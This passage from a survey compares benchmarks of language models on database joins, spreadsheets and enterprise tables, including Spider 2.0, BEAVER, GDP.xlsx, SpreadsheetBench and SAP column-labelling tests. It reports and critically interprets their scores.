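Company databases can have hundreds of tables. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from three private data warehouses, which are databases that organisations use for reporting and analysis. One of its questions involves the rooms in a university's "Stata building", and answering it takes five tables and six joins. One join links the column `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in a table of rooms to `MEET_PLACE` in a table of courses. The names have nothing in common, and the database has no foreign key, a declaration that one column refers to another table's key. The table of rooms also lacks the building's name, so the model has to look up Stata's number, 32, in a separate table of buildings and put it into a query that doesn't use that table.

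Without foreign keys, a model has to infer the links between tables, and the risk of inferring a false link grows with the number of tables that could be joined. On average, a table can join with 1.6 others in Spider, 2.5 in BIRD and 9.8 in BEAVER.

To narrow down a large collection of tables, many systems use a search model that turns the question and every table into lists of numbers, then picks the tables closest to the question. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, tested such models on 209 questions, using tables from the Spider and BIRD databases. For each question, they made close copies of the right table that did not contain the answer. The best search model ranked the right table or one of its copies first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the right table itself first for only 18.2%. Adding a step that checked whether each candidate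 could answer the question raised the share with the right table first to 57.4%.

A Qwen3 reasoning model then answered the questions. Its F1 score was 0.755 with the right table alone and 0.330 with the five tables that the search ranked highest. The published figures imply that those five included the right table about two-thirds of the time. If the model had used it as well as it did when given that table alone, it would have scored about 0.50. So roughly 0.25 of the drop came from the right table being missing and 0.17 from distraction by the other tables. This is unusually direct evidence that extra tables hurt performance, although these tables were close copies by design.

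McMillan's agents found the right tables far more reliably, but they searched written descriptions of the tables, which would not help them tell apart two tables that differ only in their rows.

### From WikiSQL to Spider 2.0

The main benchmarks differ far more in the size of their databases than in the number of tables a query uses. Chen, Wenz and colleagues give these averages:

| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Tables per query | Joins per query | Tokens per query |
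|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 22 |
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 37 |
| MMQA | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 35 |
| Spider 2.0-Lite | 52.6 | 803.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 145 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 317 |

(Lei and colleagues count 54 columns per database in BIRD, probably because they used a different subset. The figures for tables and joins per query in Spider 2.0 cover only the reference queries that are public.)

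Spider 2.0 has almost eight times as many tables to search as BIRD, and its queries are four times as long, but its typical query uses only about one more table. A low score on Spider 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that models are bad at joining tables.

#### WikiSQL and Spider

WikiSQL has 15,878 test questions, each about a single Wikipedia table. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that its questions need only limited SQL. Since none of them requires a join, the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can pick the right columns and conditions.

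Spider, released in 2018, introduced questions over several tables, but its databases are small and have clear column names. Lei and colleagues report that methods based on GPT-4 reached 91.2% on Spider, so the benchmark leaves little room to distinguish between good systems.

#### BIRD

BIRD came closer to real use, with 12,751 questions about 95 databases totalling 33.4 GB, whose values keep their original, often untidy form. The benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 36.5% for OpenAI's Codex as the best of the first results, from February 2023. GPT-4 reached 54.9% that July, and a system using GPT-4o reached 71.8% a year later. The best score that Chen, Wenz and colleagues cite is about 82%, also with GPT-4o. Google Cloud reports 76.1% in a category that restricts elaborate processing around the model. Data engineers and database students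 scored 93.0%.

Each BIRD question can come with a hint that explains what a term means in the data, for example that a loan requires an account of type "OWNER". Some systems took the test both with and without these hints:

| System | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 24.1 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Codex | 36.5 | 24.9 | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT | 39.3 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| IBM's ExSL with Granite 20B | 67.9 | 57.1 | 10.7 |

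Both tests used the same tables and joins. Weak and strong systems alike scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower without the explanations, so a gap of that size between two database benchmarks could easily have nothing to do with the number of tables.

#### Spider 2.0

For Spider 2.0, Lei and colleagues collected databases from applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce, accepting only those that had more than 200 columns or stored lists and records inside single columns. They took queries from tutorials and forums, then rewrote them so that models could not answer by recalling the originals. The version that runs entirely on the cloud database Snowflake has 547 questions about 152 databases, which average 812 columns each.

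Methods that did well on the older benchmarks failed almost completely on this one. All three in this table used GPT-4o:

| Method | Spider (%) | BIRD (%) | Spider 2.0, Snowflake version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 87.2 | 66.7 | 1.3 |
| DAIL-SQL | 86.6 | 57.4 | 2.2 |
| DIN-SQL | 85.3 | 55.9 | 0.0 |

The best initial result, 23.8%, came from an agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview and could explore the database and test its queries. The agent solved 39.8% of the questions whose reference query had fewer than 80 words and symbols, but 15.6% of those with 160 or more.

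Fewer than a fifth of the errors came directly from handling several tables. In a sample of 300 cases, Lei and colleagues attributed 8.3% of the errors to joins and 10.1% to choosing the wrong tables. They attributed 16.6% to wrong columns and 35.5% to faulty analysis, such as misusing a function or planning the steps badly. The share involving joins could be higher, because a query with a faulty calculation may also contain a bad join.

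By May 2026, the top score on Lei and colleagues' leaderboard for the Snowflake version had risen to 90.3%, from a system called Native mini. Much of the progress came from the software around the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.6% in Lei and colleagues' basic agent but 63.8% in a system called DSR-SQL. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.8% in the basic agent and 61.4% in one built by the Chinese company Meituan.

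The rise from 23.8% to 90.3% probably overstates how much better systems have become at querying an unfamiliar database. In December 2024, the maintainers released the correct results for every question, so developers can tune their systems to the test. They have also revised the scoring several times, and both Spider 2.0 and BIRD contain wrong reference answers. General models score much lower in *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a ranking by the AI company Interfaze that uses the version of the benchmark that runs on three database systems. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.6% there and Gemini 3.8 Flash 46.7%. Interfaze ranks its own model first, at 52.9%, so the comparison needs some caution.

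### LiveSQLBench and BEAVER

The BIRD team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) adds new databases and questions with each release, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training. Some tasks require changing the database instead of answering a question. In March 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 led with 41.6% on the first two releases combined, and the same model without an agent scored 39.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from working as an agent, rising from 30.5% to 39.0%.

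The three releases allow a rough test of database size. The project's code repository, bird-bench's *LiveSQLBench* (2025), lists the total numbers of tables and columns, from which one can work out the averages. The scores are from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, who tested several recent models with reasoning switched off:

| Release | Tables per database | Columns per database | Questions | Qwen3.8-Max (%) | Kimi-K3 (%) | GLM-5.2 (%) |
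|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Lite | 10 | 127 | 270 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 44.8 |
| Base-Full | 11 | 91 | 600 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 30.3 |
| Large | 54 | 986 | 480 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 26.3 |

The databases in Large have about five times as many tables and eleven times as many columns as those in Base-Full, yet the three models scored only 1 to 4 percentage points lower on Large. Given the number of questions, chance alone could explain such small differences.

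The models lost far more, 12 to 15 points, between Base-Lite and Base-Full, whose databases are about the same size. Base-Lite has clean data and precise requests, while Base-Full has missing values, duplicates, inconsistent formats and more colloquial questions. For example, a user might ask which archaeological sites have "the most robust digital records" instead of asking for a named index. Base-Lite is also the oldest release, so models may have seen more of it in training.

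The databases and questions differ between releases, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Large also includes business rules that change from one release to the next, which should make it harder. Even so, the results suggest that a large number of tables is not the main obstacle for current models.

BEAVER is harder still, with the best agents using GPT-5.2 answering 10.8% of its questions correctly. The current version has 9,128 questions, but only 254 come directly from the organisations' own queries and reports. The team drafted the rest with GPT-5.2, using patterns from the real queries, and experts checked them.

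Chen, Wenz and colleagues then gave the systems hints that contained the right tables, join keys and columns, the necessary background facts and a breakdown of the question into steps. Accuracy rose by 19 points to 30.1%. Finding this information is clearly a large part of the problem, but about 70% of the answers were still wrong even with the hints. The reference queries use eight functions on average and often nest one query inside another, so they are hard to write even with the right tables. The systems received all the hints together, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the tables and keys.

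### MMQA and CITBench

MMQA comes closer to testing joins without a difficult search for the right tables, because its average database has only 2.3 tables and nearly all of them are relevant. According to *TaTToo* (2025), it has 3,312 relational tables from 138 subject areas, and each question comes with two or three linked tables. The questions ask for a number, a count, a list or a selection of items. Annotations record the keys and a correct SQL query.

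MMQA also tests how well a model copes with long inputs. *TQA-Bench* (2024) notes that MMQA puts whole databases into the prompt, which can make it too long for common models. Developers then have to truncate the tables or select parts of them. Since the databases have few columns, most of the length must come from rows, and the number of rows hardly affects a system that writes SQL.

In *TABQAWORLD*, the kind of question evidently affected scores more than the number of tables did. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that read tables in Markdown scored 71.2% on questions about single Wikipedia tables and 58.4% on MMQA, whose questions involve several tables. But it scored only 36.4% on questions from MMTU, most of which involve one table. Faulty reference answers also lower scores on MMQA, and *EviDARL* (2026) corrected wrong and empty ones before using the data.

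Nan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CITBench*, vary the number of tables more deliberately. Their 1,296 tasks ask a model to match, clean, extend or reshape tables. The tasks come in four tiers. The base tier has simple rules, and the higher tiers add more complex rules, then more input tables, then more steps. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit:

| Tier | Average of all models | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
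|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.6 | 92.3 | 85.6 | 77.4 |
| Complex rules | 68.0 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 65.3 |
| More input tables | 48.5 | 60.2 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| More steps | 27.3 | 40.4 | 27.1 | 41.2 |

On average, scores fell by 12.6 points with complex rules, by another 19.5 with more tables and by another 21.2 with more steps. Only the 19.5-point drop could come from adding tables, and several features of the benchmark make it a poor estimate of their effect.

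DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on the tier with more steps than on the previous tier, and the share of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 26.8% to 36.2%. Adding steps cannot make the same task easier, so the tiers probably contain different tasks. DeepSeek's results also varied widely between repeated attempts, which could explain some of the rise.

The kind of work probably changes between tiers too. Models averaged 36.0 on matching tasks, compared with 57.0 on cleaning, 70.1 on reshaping and 78.5 on extending tables. Matching columns or records usually requires at least two tables, so the tier with more input tables likely contains more matching tasks. Matching is relevant to joins because it is much like finding a key. But low matching scores do not show that adding a second table makes other tasks equally hard.

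The scoring may exaggerate the drop further. A result with the wrong number of rows or columns gets zero, even if the rest is correct. Joins can easily drop or duplicate rows, as the second trainee at Elm showed, so errors on questions over several tables are more likely to score zero than errors on single-table questions.

Table width affected some models' scores by a similar amount. GPT-5.2 scored 80.7 on tables of modest size and 67.8 on wide ones, a difference of 13 points. The difference for Qwen3-14B was 24 points.

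### When extra tables matter

CITBench scores fall when tasks have more input tables, but the simple SQL pipeline in RePairTQA was more accurate on questions about several tables than on questions about one. These results are compatible because the systems had different tasks. RePairTQA's multi-table questions come from MMQA, where a query typically needs a single join, and the SQL pipeline received the keys. Once a query names the correct key, the database program matches the rows without error, however many there are. In CITBench, a model often has to work out which columns or records correspond.

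Extra tables therefore seem to do the most harm when several look alike, when the keys are undeclared, or when the model has to read every row itself. A database with clear names and declared keys avoids much of this harm, even if it is large. The small drop on LiveSQLBench's largest databases and the small share of join errors on Spider 2.0 both support this. Still, none of these benchmarks varies only the number of tables while keeping the question and data the same, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

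Long queries, unexplained codes and vague questions explain low scores on relational tables better than joins do. The strongest evidence is that BIRD's hints changed the score by more than ten points while the tables stayed the same.

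## Benchmarks built on whole spreadsheets

To use a workbook, a model often has to work out from its layout what each cell means and how the worksheets fit together. But Ren, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* that most methods based on language models treat spreadsheets as plain text, which removes much of the layout.

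### What plain text leaves out

Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, describe a typical conversion step by step. A program goes through each worksheet from left to right and top to bottom, puts commas between the values, and writes the worksheet's name above them. The shop workbook would come out roughly like this:

```
=== Sheet: Sales ===
Shop,Region,March
Alder,North,120
Birch,South,90
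Cedar,North,80
Dogwood,North,60
Elm,South,50
Total,,400

=== Sheet: Notes ===
Yellow means provisional
```

The text keeps the note about yellow but not the yellow coloring. The total appears only as 400, because the program copies the last saved result of each formula and omits the formula. A cell that takes its value from another worksheet likewise becomes an ordinary number. The text also leaves out row numbers and column letters, so a model has to count rows and columns to find cell C5.

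Financial workbooks often use bold type to mark subtotals, and may use fill colours to separate one fund from the next. When a workbook is converted to plain text for a model, this formatting is lost, so a subtotal looks like any other row. The text also includes the values in hidden rows without marking them as hidden, and it omits comments and pasted images.

Merged cells cause a different problem, because the program keeps only the value in the top left corner. If the shop workbook had sales and returns for two months under merged headings, the text would begin like this:

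```
Shop,March,,April,
,Sales,Returns,Sales,Returns
Alder,120,4,135,6
```

The 4 is the March value for returns, but the cell above "Returns" is empty, so the model has to infer that "March" covers both columns.

### Stacked headings and several worksheets

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MiMoTable*, collected 428 real spreadsheets in Chinese and English and tested models on questions about them. They classed a file as simple if it had one worksheet with a single row or column of headings. Hard files had several tables on one worksheet, or stacked headings spread over several worksheets or files. GPT-4o answered the same questions in two ways, by reading the tables as text and by running code on the files:

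| Files | Reading text (%) | Running code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Hard | 62.1 | 50.8 |

Code was 8 points ahead on simple files and 11 points behind on hard ones. Li and colleagues think the model often could not write code that found the right data in a complicated layout. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers by running code, and experts then corrected them, so any bias in the test should have favoured code. The decline from simple to hard files is less informative because each file had its own questions. Current agents usually inspect a file before writing code for it, which GPT-4o may have done less well in 2024.

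Stacked headings are less difficult for a model once it has worked out how they fit together. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 708 public tables with stacked headings, tables nested inside tables and coloured cells. GPT-4o first turned the headings into a tree, in which "March" would branch into "Sales" and "Returns", and then matched the words of the question to the branches. Exact-match accuracy on calculation questions rose from 38.7% to 53.3%. The method also gives the model several rounds to reach an answer, but the tree itself helped, since GPT-4o's average score over all tasks fell from 63.3 to 55.3 without it.

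DeepSeek-R1 got 70.3% of the same calculation questions right without a tree, so a good reasoning model can apparently reconstruct much of the structure unaided. Images again worked less well than text. GPT-4o scored about 15 points lower on average with an image than with text, and adding the image to the text raised its accuracy on fact checking and calculation by only 2 to 3 points.

### Private equity workbooks as text

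Ravnik and colleagues studied the workbooks that private equity funds send to investors, which list the companies each fund has bought and sold. Real workbooks are confidential, so the team made 24 synthetic files with the layouts of eight real ones. Each model received whole workbooks as text and answered about 500 questions without running code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 82.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.2%. The scoring is fairly lenient, since it accepts numbers that are up to 5% off.

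Together, the three models had these scores:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Has the fund sold this company? | 93.6 |
| Listing | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 93.3 |
| Filtering | Which funds still own companies? | 84.1 |
| Sorting | Rank all companies by earnings at purchase | 79.2 |
| Totals, averages and extremes | What was the average value at purchase in each fund? | 76.2 |
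| Counting | How many companies does each fund still own? | 66.7 |
| Medians | What is the median ratio of debt to earnings? | 33.3 |

The models could usually find a value but often miscalculated when a question required many values. Code would easily handle the sorting and the medians, but counting also depends on knowing where one fund ends and the next begins, and converting the spreadsheet to text makes those boundaries harder to see. Reasoning helped a great deal, and with it switched off, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.7%.

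Each workbook exists in three versions, which gives a rough test of layout. Two versions of the second workbook have about 59 companies each, and both put the fund's name on a separate row instead of in a column. The ten models averaged 55.2% on the first of these and 86.2% on the second. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that the missing fund column made the first version hard, but the second version lacks it too. Unlike the first, the second has a row of averages under each fund, which marks where the fund ends and contains some of the answers. With 21 questions per version, the gap is six or seven questions, so part of it could be chance.

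File size also affected accuracy. The largest file, with 152 companies, had the lowest average score (48.6%), while a version with a third of the rows removed averaged 67.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 82% of questions correctly on the largest file, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 55%.

### Choosing which parts of a workbook to show

Many workbooks are too large to include in full in a model's prompt. *From Rows to Reasoning* (Gulati and Sarguroh, 2026) compared two ways of selecting which parts to include. Its benchmark, FRTR-Bench, has 157 questions about 30 synthetic workbooks, which contain 3.9 million cells and 53 images in total.

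Their own method splits a workbook into rows, columns, rectangular blocks and images, then finds the ten pieces that best match the question. The alternative is SpreadsheetLLM, an earlier method that compresses a worksheet into a shorter text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on FRTR-Bench and on an older benchmark of single worksheets:

| Model | FRTR-Bench, search | FRTR-Bench, compression | Single worksheets, search | Single worksheets, compression | Single worksheets, full text |
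|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 13 | 84 | 91 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 18 | 87 | 90 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 24 | 85 | 89 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 6 | 77 | 78 | 35 |

On FRTR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than five times as accurate with search as with compression. But Gulati and Sarguroh ran the compression method themselves and had to adapt it, because its inventors designed it for one worksheet at a time. The adaptation may explain part of the gap, since Claude scored 93% with search and 18% with compression even on workbooks with fewer than 5,000 rows. Images explain little of the gap, because only 23 of the 157 questions depend on them.

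Comparing versions of the paper's method avoids this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18% when the search could return only columns and images, 52% with rows instead of columns, 58% with blocks, and 74% with everything. The model, questions and workbooks were the same each time, so the fourfold difference in accuracy came only from what the search could return.

Claude scored about the same on the largest workbooks, with 20,000 to 210,000 rows, as on those with 5,000 to 20,000 (67% and 66%). Gulati and Sarguroh explain that the largest are mostly repetitive logs, whereas the medium ones often have several similar worksheets that the search can confuse. The scoring may also help, because it accepts a correct formula as an answer. To give `=SUM(B2:B15)`, a model has to identify which cells to add but doesn't have to read or add their values.

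### GDP.xlsx

An agent can avoid a fixed selection by opening the workbook and deciding where to look. Garre and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, tested this with requests that professionals in 13 fields wrote as if to a colleague. The 70 requests come with 791 grading criteria, 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files. The files contain 2.18 million filled cells in total. Only 12 of the requests contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent usually has to find the right place itself.

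Most requests combine several difficulties:

| What the agent has to do | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apply rules and conditions | 50 | Notice periods or eligibility rules |
| Connect worksheets | 41 | A rule on one worksheet governs records on another |
| Calculate in several steps | 29 | Compound growth or a cost total built from parts |
| Choose the right source | 24 | A summary total that leaves out a row |
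| Read layout or formatting | 21 | Struck-through text, colours, comments or drawn shapes |
| Follow a required format | 15 | Named columns or a fixed number of sentences |
| Notice a false or unanswerable part | 14 | A figure in the request that the file contradicts |
| Clean the data | 8 | Duplicates and misspelt names |

Connecting worksheets is similar to joining database tables, but a workbook rarely declares which columns match.

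Garre and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with five attempts each per request. As of September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led, passing 38.3% of attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. No other combination exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%. Progress has been fast. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026.

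#### Four failed attempts

Garre and colleagues describe four failures in detail. In one, the model Muse Spark 1.3 was given a property manager's workbook and asked for the tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that someone can use. It correctly listed the six tenancies with discounts but missed three that qualify only through a break clause. These clauses are on a separate worksheet, where a filter hides one of them. A program can still read filtered rows, so the filter alone does not explain the omission.

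In the second case, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra had to find the codes that a medical study uses for housebound patients. It gave three codes, all correct, but the file has eight. It also failed to mention that one of the study's forms has no field for arthritis.

The third request was for the number of a power cabinet in an equipment register of about 16,000 cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong cabinet, which appears in a list of signals. The correct cabinet is labeled only in a diagram pasted onto another worksheet.

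In the last case, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products as ready because they looked equally complete on the main worksheet. Another worksheet shows who handles each pending certification, which rules out one of the products. The model wrongly stated that the workbook did not contain this information.

Only the cabinet case depends on something outside the cells. In the other three, the missing evidence was in ordinary cells that the agent either did not read or did not connect to the request. Garre and colleagues suggest listing every worksheet and embedded object before answering, then checking each part of the request separately. But four chosen cases can't show how common each kind of failure is.

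#### How much formatting and file type could explain

At least half of Gemini 4 Argon's failures came on requests that do not depend on layout or formatting. Layout or formatting affects the answer in 21 of the 70 requests. Even if the model failed every attempt at those 21, it would still have had to fail about 45% of its attempts at the other 49 to score 38.3% overall.

Garre and colleagues do not publish separate scores for workbooks and CSV files, but the total again limits what those scores could be. If Gemini 4 Argon passed every attempt on the 12 CSV files, its pass rate on workbooks was 25.5%. If it passed none, the rate was 46.2%. CSV files could be much easier than workbooks or much harder. Even separate scores would not isolate the effect of file type, because the requests differ too.

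Plain files can be difficult. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on government data files averaging 210,000 rows and found low accuracy even for leading models working as agents.

#### Reasons for caution

The professionals started from work in which AI models had already failed them. This makes the benchmark good at distinguishing between strong models, but it also means 38.3% is not an estimate of how often a model would succeed on ordinary office requests. Garre and colleagues also do not report how well people do on the same requests.

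Because one missed criterion fails an attempt, many failed answers may be mostly right. The list of six tenancies failed although every entry was correct. That verdict is reasonable for a manager who needs to know every lease that could end, but harsh for someone who wants a first draft.

The benchmark has only 70 requests, so the leading score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, and small differences between models mean little. The score excludes attempts that ran out of time, which could inflate slow models' results.

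### Building and repairing workbooks

GDP.xlsx grades only the written reply. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an agent has to change the workbook itself, and a task counts as solved only if every cell matches the experts' version, including cells the agent should not have changed. The best overall result is 34.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

| Task | Worksheets per file | Cells to change | Claude Opus 4.6: cells right / tasks solved (%) | GPT-5.2: cells right / tasks solved (%) |
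|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a template | 1.2 | 66 | 92.0 / 52.6 | 83.8 / 35.1 |
| Build a financial model | 15.3 | 1,165 | 89.7 / 34.0 | 87.1 / 33.0 |
| Find and repair errors | 21.1 | 657 | 50.4 / 12.0 | 39.1 / 8.0 |
| Draw charts | 1.7 | 88 | – / 62.5 | – / 45.8 |

(Charts follow a different rule. On the project's website, Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, count a chart as correct if it meets more than 70% of the experts' checks.)

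The number of worksheets seems to matter less than one might expect. Financial model files have about thirteen times as many worksheets as template files, yet GPT-5.2 got a slightly larger share of cells right on the financial models and solved almost as many tasks. Claude's share of correct cells was only two points lower on the financial models, though it solved far fewer whole tasks. The comparison is rough because the two groups involve different work.

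Repairs were much harder. The files are larger than those for financial models, and the instructions don't identify the errors or their locations. Claude corrected 87% of the target cells when the error was a wrong plus or minus sign. When a formula displayed an error such as `#REF!`, which means the formula refers to a cell that no longer exists, the best model corrected only 22%. An automated review of Claude's failed attempts found that Claude most often inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells.

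Wrong cells tend to come in groups, since one faulty formula can spoil every cell that depends on it. Claude produced a perfect financial model in a third of cases, which would almost never happen if its errors were spread evenly and independently over a thousand cells. In one banking workbook, Claude wrote textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them at the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells were correct.

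The software around a model also affected how many tasks it solved. On 50 tasks, the open model GLM-5 solved 15.5% with the benchmark's own agent and 8.7% with each of two general coding agents, although the share of correct cells differed by no more than about four points across the three. Products built into spreadsheet software did no better, and the best of the four tested, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4% on a sample of 30 tasks.

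### Why scores on the original SpreadsheetBench are so much higher

The original SpreadsheetBench has 912 questions from Excel forums. Most come with several versions of the file, so a solution has to work on more than one set of data. An early leaderboard reproduced by the software company Shortcut listed Shortcut's own agent first, at 59.25%, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel at 57.2%. Ma and colleagues later listed a best score of 70.48% on all 912 questions. In June 2026, an agent from the Chinese office software WPS reached 73.46%, according to GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026).

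Scores are higher still on a subset of 400 questions that experts checked in late 2025. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 got 91.25%. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* lists 370 correct answers, 19 debatable and 11 wrong. LLM Stats' *SpreadSheetBench-v1* gives Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max a score of 87.0% but doesn't specify which set of questions the model answered.

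At this level, small differences in score are mostly luck. Sigurðarson's team ran an identical agent five times on 100 tasks, and the agent passed 12 of them in some runs and failed them in others. Over seven full runs with Claude Sonnet 5, only 14 of the 400 tasks failed every time.

Sigurðarson, whose company GRID sells software that calculates spreadsheets, credits this software with much of its agent's success. The usual Python library can read and write formulas but cannot calculate them, whereas GRID's agent can test a formula in the workbook before keeping it. This advantage is plausible, but Sigurðarson does not report results for the same agent without the software.

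Claude Sonnet 5 had a median score of 90.75% in GRID's runs on SpreadsheetBench and no more than 25% on GDP.xlsx. The agent software was different, which could explain part of the gap, but the tests also differ in several ways that make both scores believable.

A forum user normally describes the problem and often names the cells. In one task, a counter in cell B323 displays "000" and Excel warns of a circular reference. The agent has to detect that the formula's range includes its own row and shorten the range to exclude it. Fixing this formula is much easier than predicting one in MMTU, where the model is not told what the formula is for. In GDP.xlsx, the agent first has to identify the relevant worksheets and then find every record that qualifies.

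The files and the scoring differ too. SpreadsheetBench files average about 1.4 worksheets, while the median GDP.xlsx workbook has four. SpreadsheetBench checks values in fixed positions and ignores formatting, so an agent knows where its answer belongs and when it has filled the required cells. With a GDP.xlsx request, the agent has no such signal that a list is complete.

How the tasks were chosen widens the gap in scores. Experts checking SpreadsheetBench removed ambiguous questions and some that were too simple, whereas the professionals behind GDP.xlsx chose tasks that earlier models had failed. Developers can also practise on SpreadsheetBench. GRID used it for months to find faults in its software, and models may have seen some of the forum solutions in training. By contrast, Surge AI keeps 67 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks private.

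## Company tables compared with public tables

Developers train language models mostly on public text, so private company tables can be used to test whether models do better on tables like those in their training data. Models score much lower on company tables, but there are several possible reasons. Similar content may be rare or absent in the training data. The models may lack business context, such as the meaning of the code F in the shop database. Or the company tables may be larger and messier, in which case an equally large and messy public table would be about as hard.

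Most of the evidence comes from column type annotation, the task of saying what kind of thing a column holds.

### Goby

*Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali and Tatbul, 2024) made an early comparison of model performance on company and public tables. Its company data came from Goby, a benchmark built from an event promotion business's 1,187 tables of concerts, shows and other events, which average 3,405 rows and 20 columns. GPT-3.5 achieved an F1 score of 0.71 when labelling Goby's columns and 0.89 on VizNet, a public collection drawn largely from web tables and open government data.

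As in join detection, F1 combines precision and recall. When there are many column types, researchers calculate F1 for each type and then average the results, so the final score depends on the kind of average they use. If a model's F1 is 0.9 on 90 columns of cities and 0.3 on 10 columns of deadline dates, the plain average is 0.60, but the average weighted by the number of columns is 0.84.

The VizNet score is a weighted average. Kayali and Tatbul describe the Goby score as an unweighted average, but Demiralp, Wenz and colleagues (2024) call it weighted in an earlier report of the same result, *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks*. If the Goby score is unweighted, some of the gap between the two scores could come from the difference in averaging.

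The two scores also come from different experiments. Kayali and Tatbul took the VizNet figure from *CHORUS* (2023), an earlier paper that Kayali co-wrote. In that experiment, the model chose among 15 column types, which the team had picked because two older systems could also recognize them. On Goby, it chose among 34 types the business had devised for its own use. A longer, more specialized list makes the task harder wherever the tables come from.

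Goby's labels were private, but many of the events it lists must have been public knowledge. Professional developers wrote more than a thousand small programs to collect the rows from web pages and APIs, the interfaces through which websites supply data to other software. The gap of 0.18 is therefore weak evidence that models struggle with data they have never seen.

Kayali and Tatbul later raised the Goby score to 0.85, close to the VizNet figure. They arranged the column types in a tree, with latitude, postcode and city all under "location", for example, and put the whole tree in the prompt. But 0.85 is not comparable with either of the original scores, because they also marked the answers more leniently. An answer passed if it was in the same branch as the correct one, so "city" could pass for a column of postcodes. Providing the full tree probably did help, because the score reached only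 about 0.76 when they led the model through the tree one level at a time.

### Tables from an SAP customer

Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, had access to much more private data. SAP sells the software that many large companies use for accounting, purchasing and production. With advice from SAP's experts, the team chose 100 widely used tables from one customer's system and compared them with public collections, including SportsTables:

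| | SportsTables | SAP customer's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of columns | 21 | 46 |
| Median number of rows | 32 | 473,038 |
| Empty cells | 7% | 43% |
| Different column types | 452 | 5,089 |

The SAP tables are also harder to read because their column names are mostly short abbreviations of German terms, such as `STLNR`, and many cells contain codes instead of words.

Four models labelled the columns after seeing three random rows of each table, once with the table and column names and once without. These are their F1 scores:

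| Model | SportsTables, with names | SportsTables, without | SAP, with names | SAP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This gap is far larger than Goby's. A longer list of types does not explain it, because the team cut the SAP list to about 200 types for this comparison, similar to public benchmarks. With all 5,089 types, GPT-4o's score fell further, from 0.25 to 0.10.

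The number of rows does not explain the gap either, since the models saw only three rows per table. Giving GPT-4o 20 rows barely changed its score. All four models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the gap may be smaller today.

### Larger and messier tables

SAP's customer data is confidential, so Bodensohn and colleagues made a substitute that other researchers could use. They took 100 tables from SportsTables and had GPT-4o give them the features of the SAP tables. It added columns, turned the headings into abbreviations of German words, and replaced readable values with codes. The team also blanked out cells. Because they tested each change separately and then all of them together, the substitute also works as an experiment on the causes of the gap. GPT-4o scored as follows:

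| Version of the tables | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
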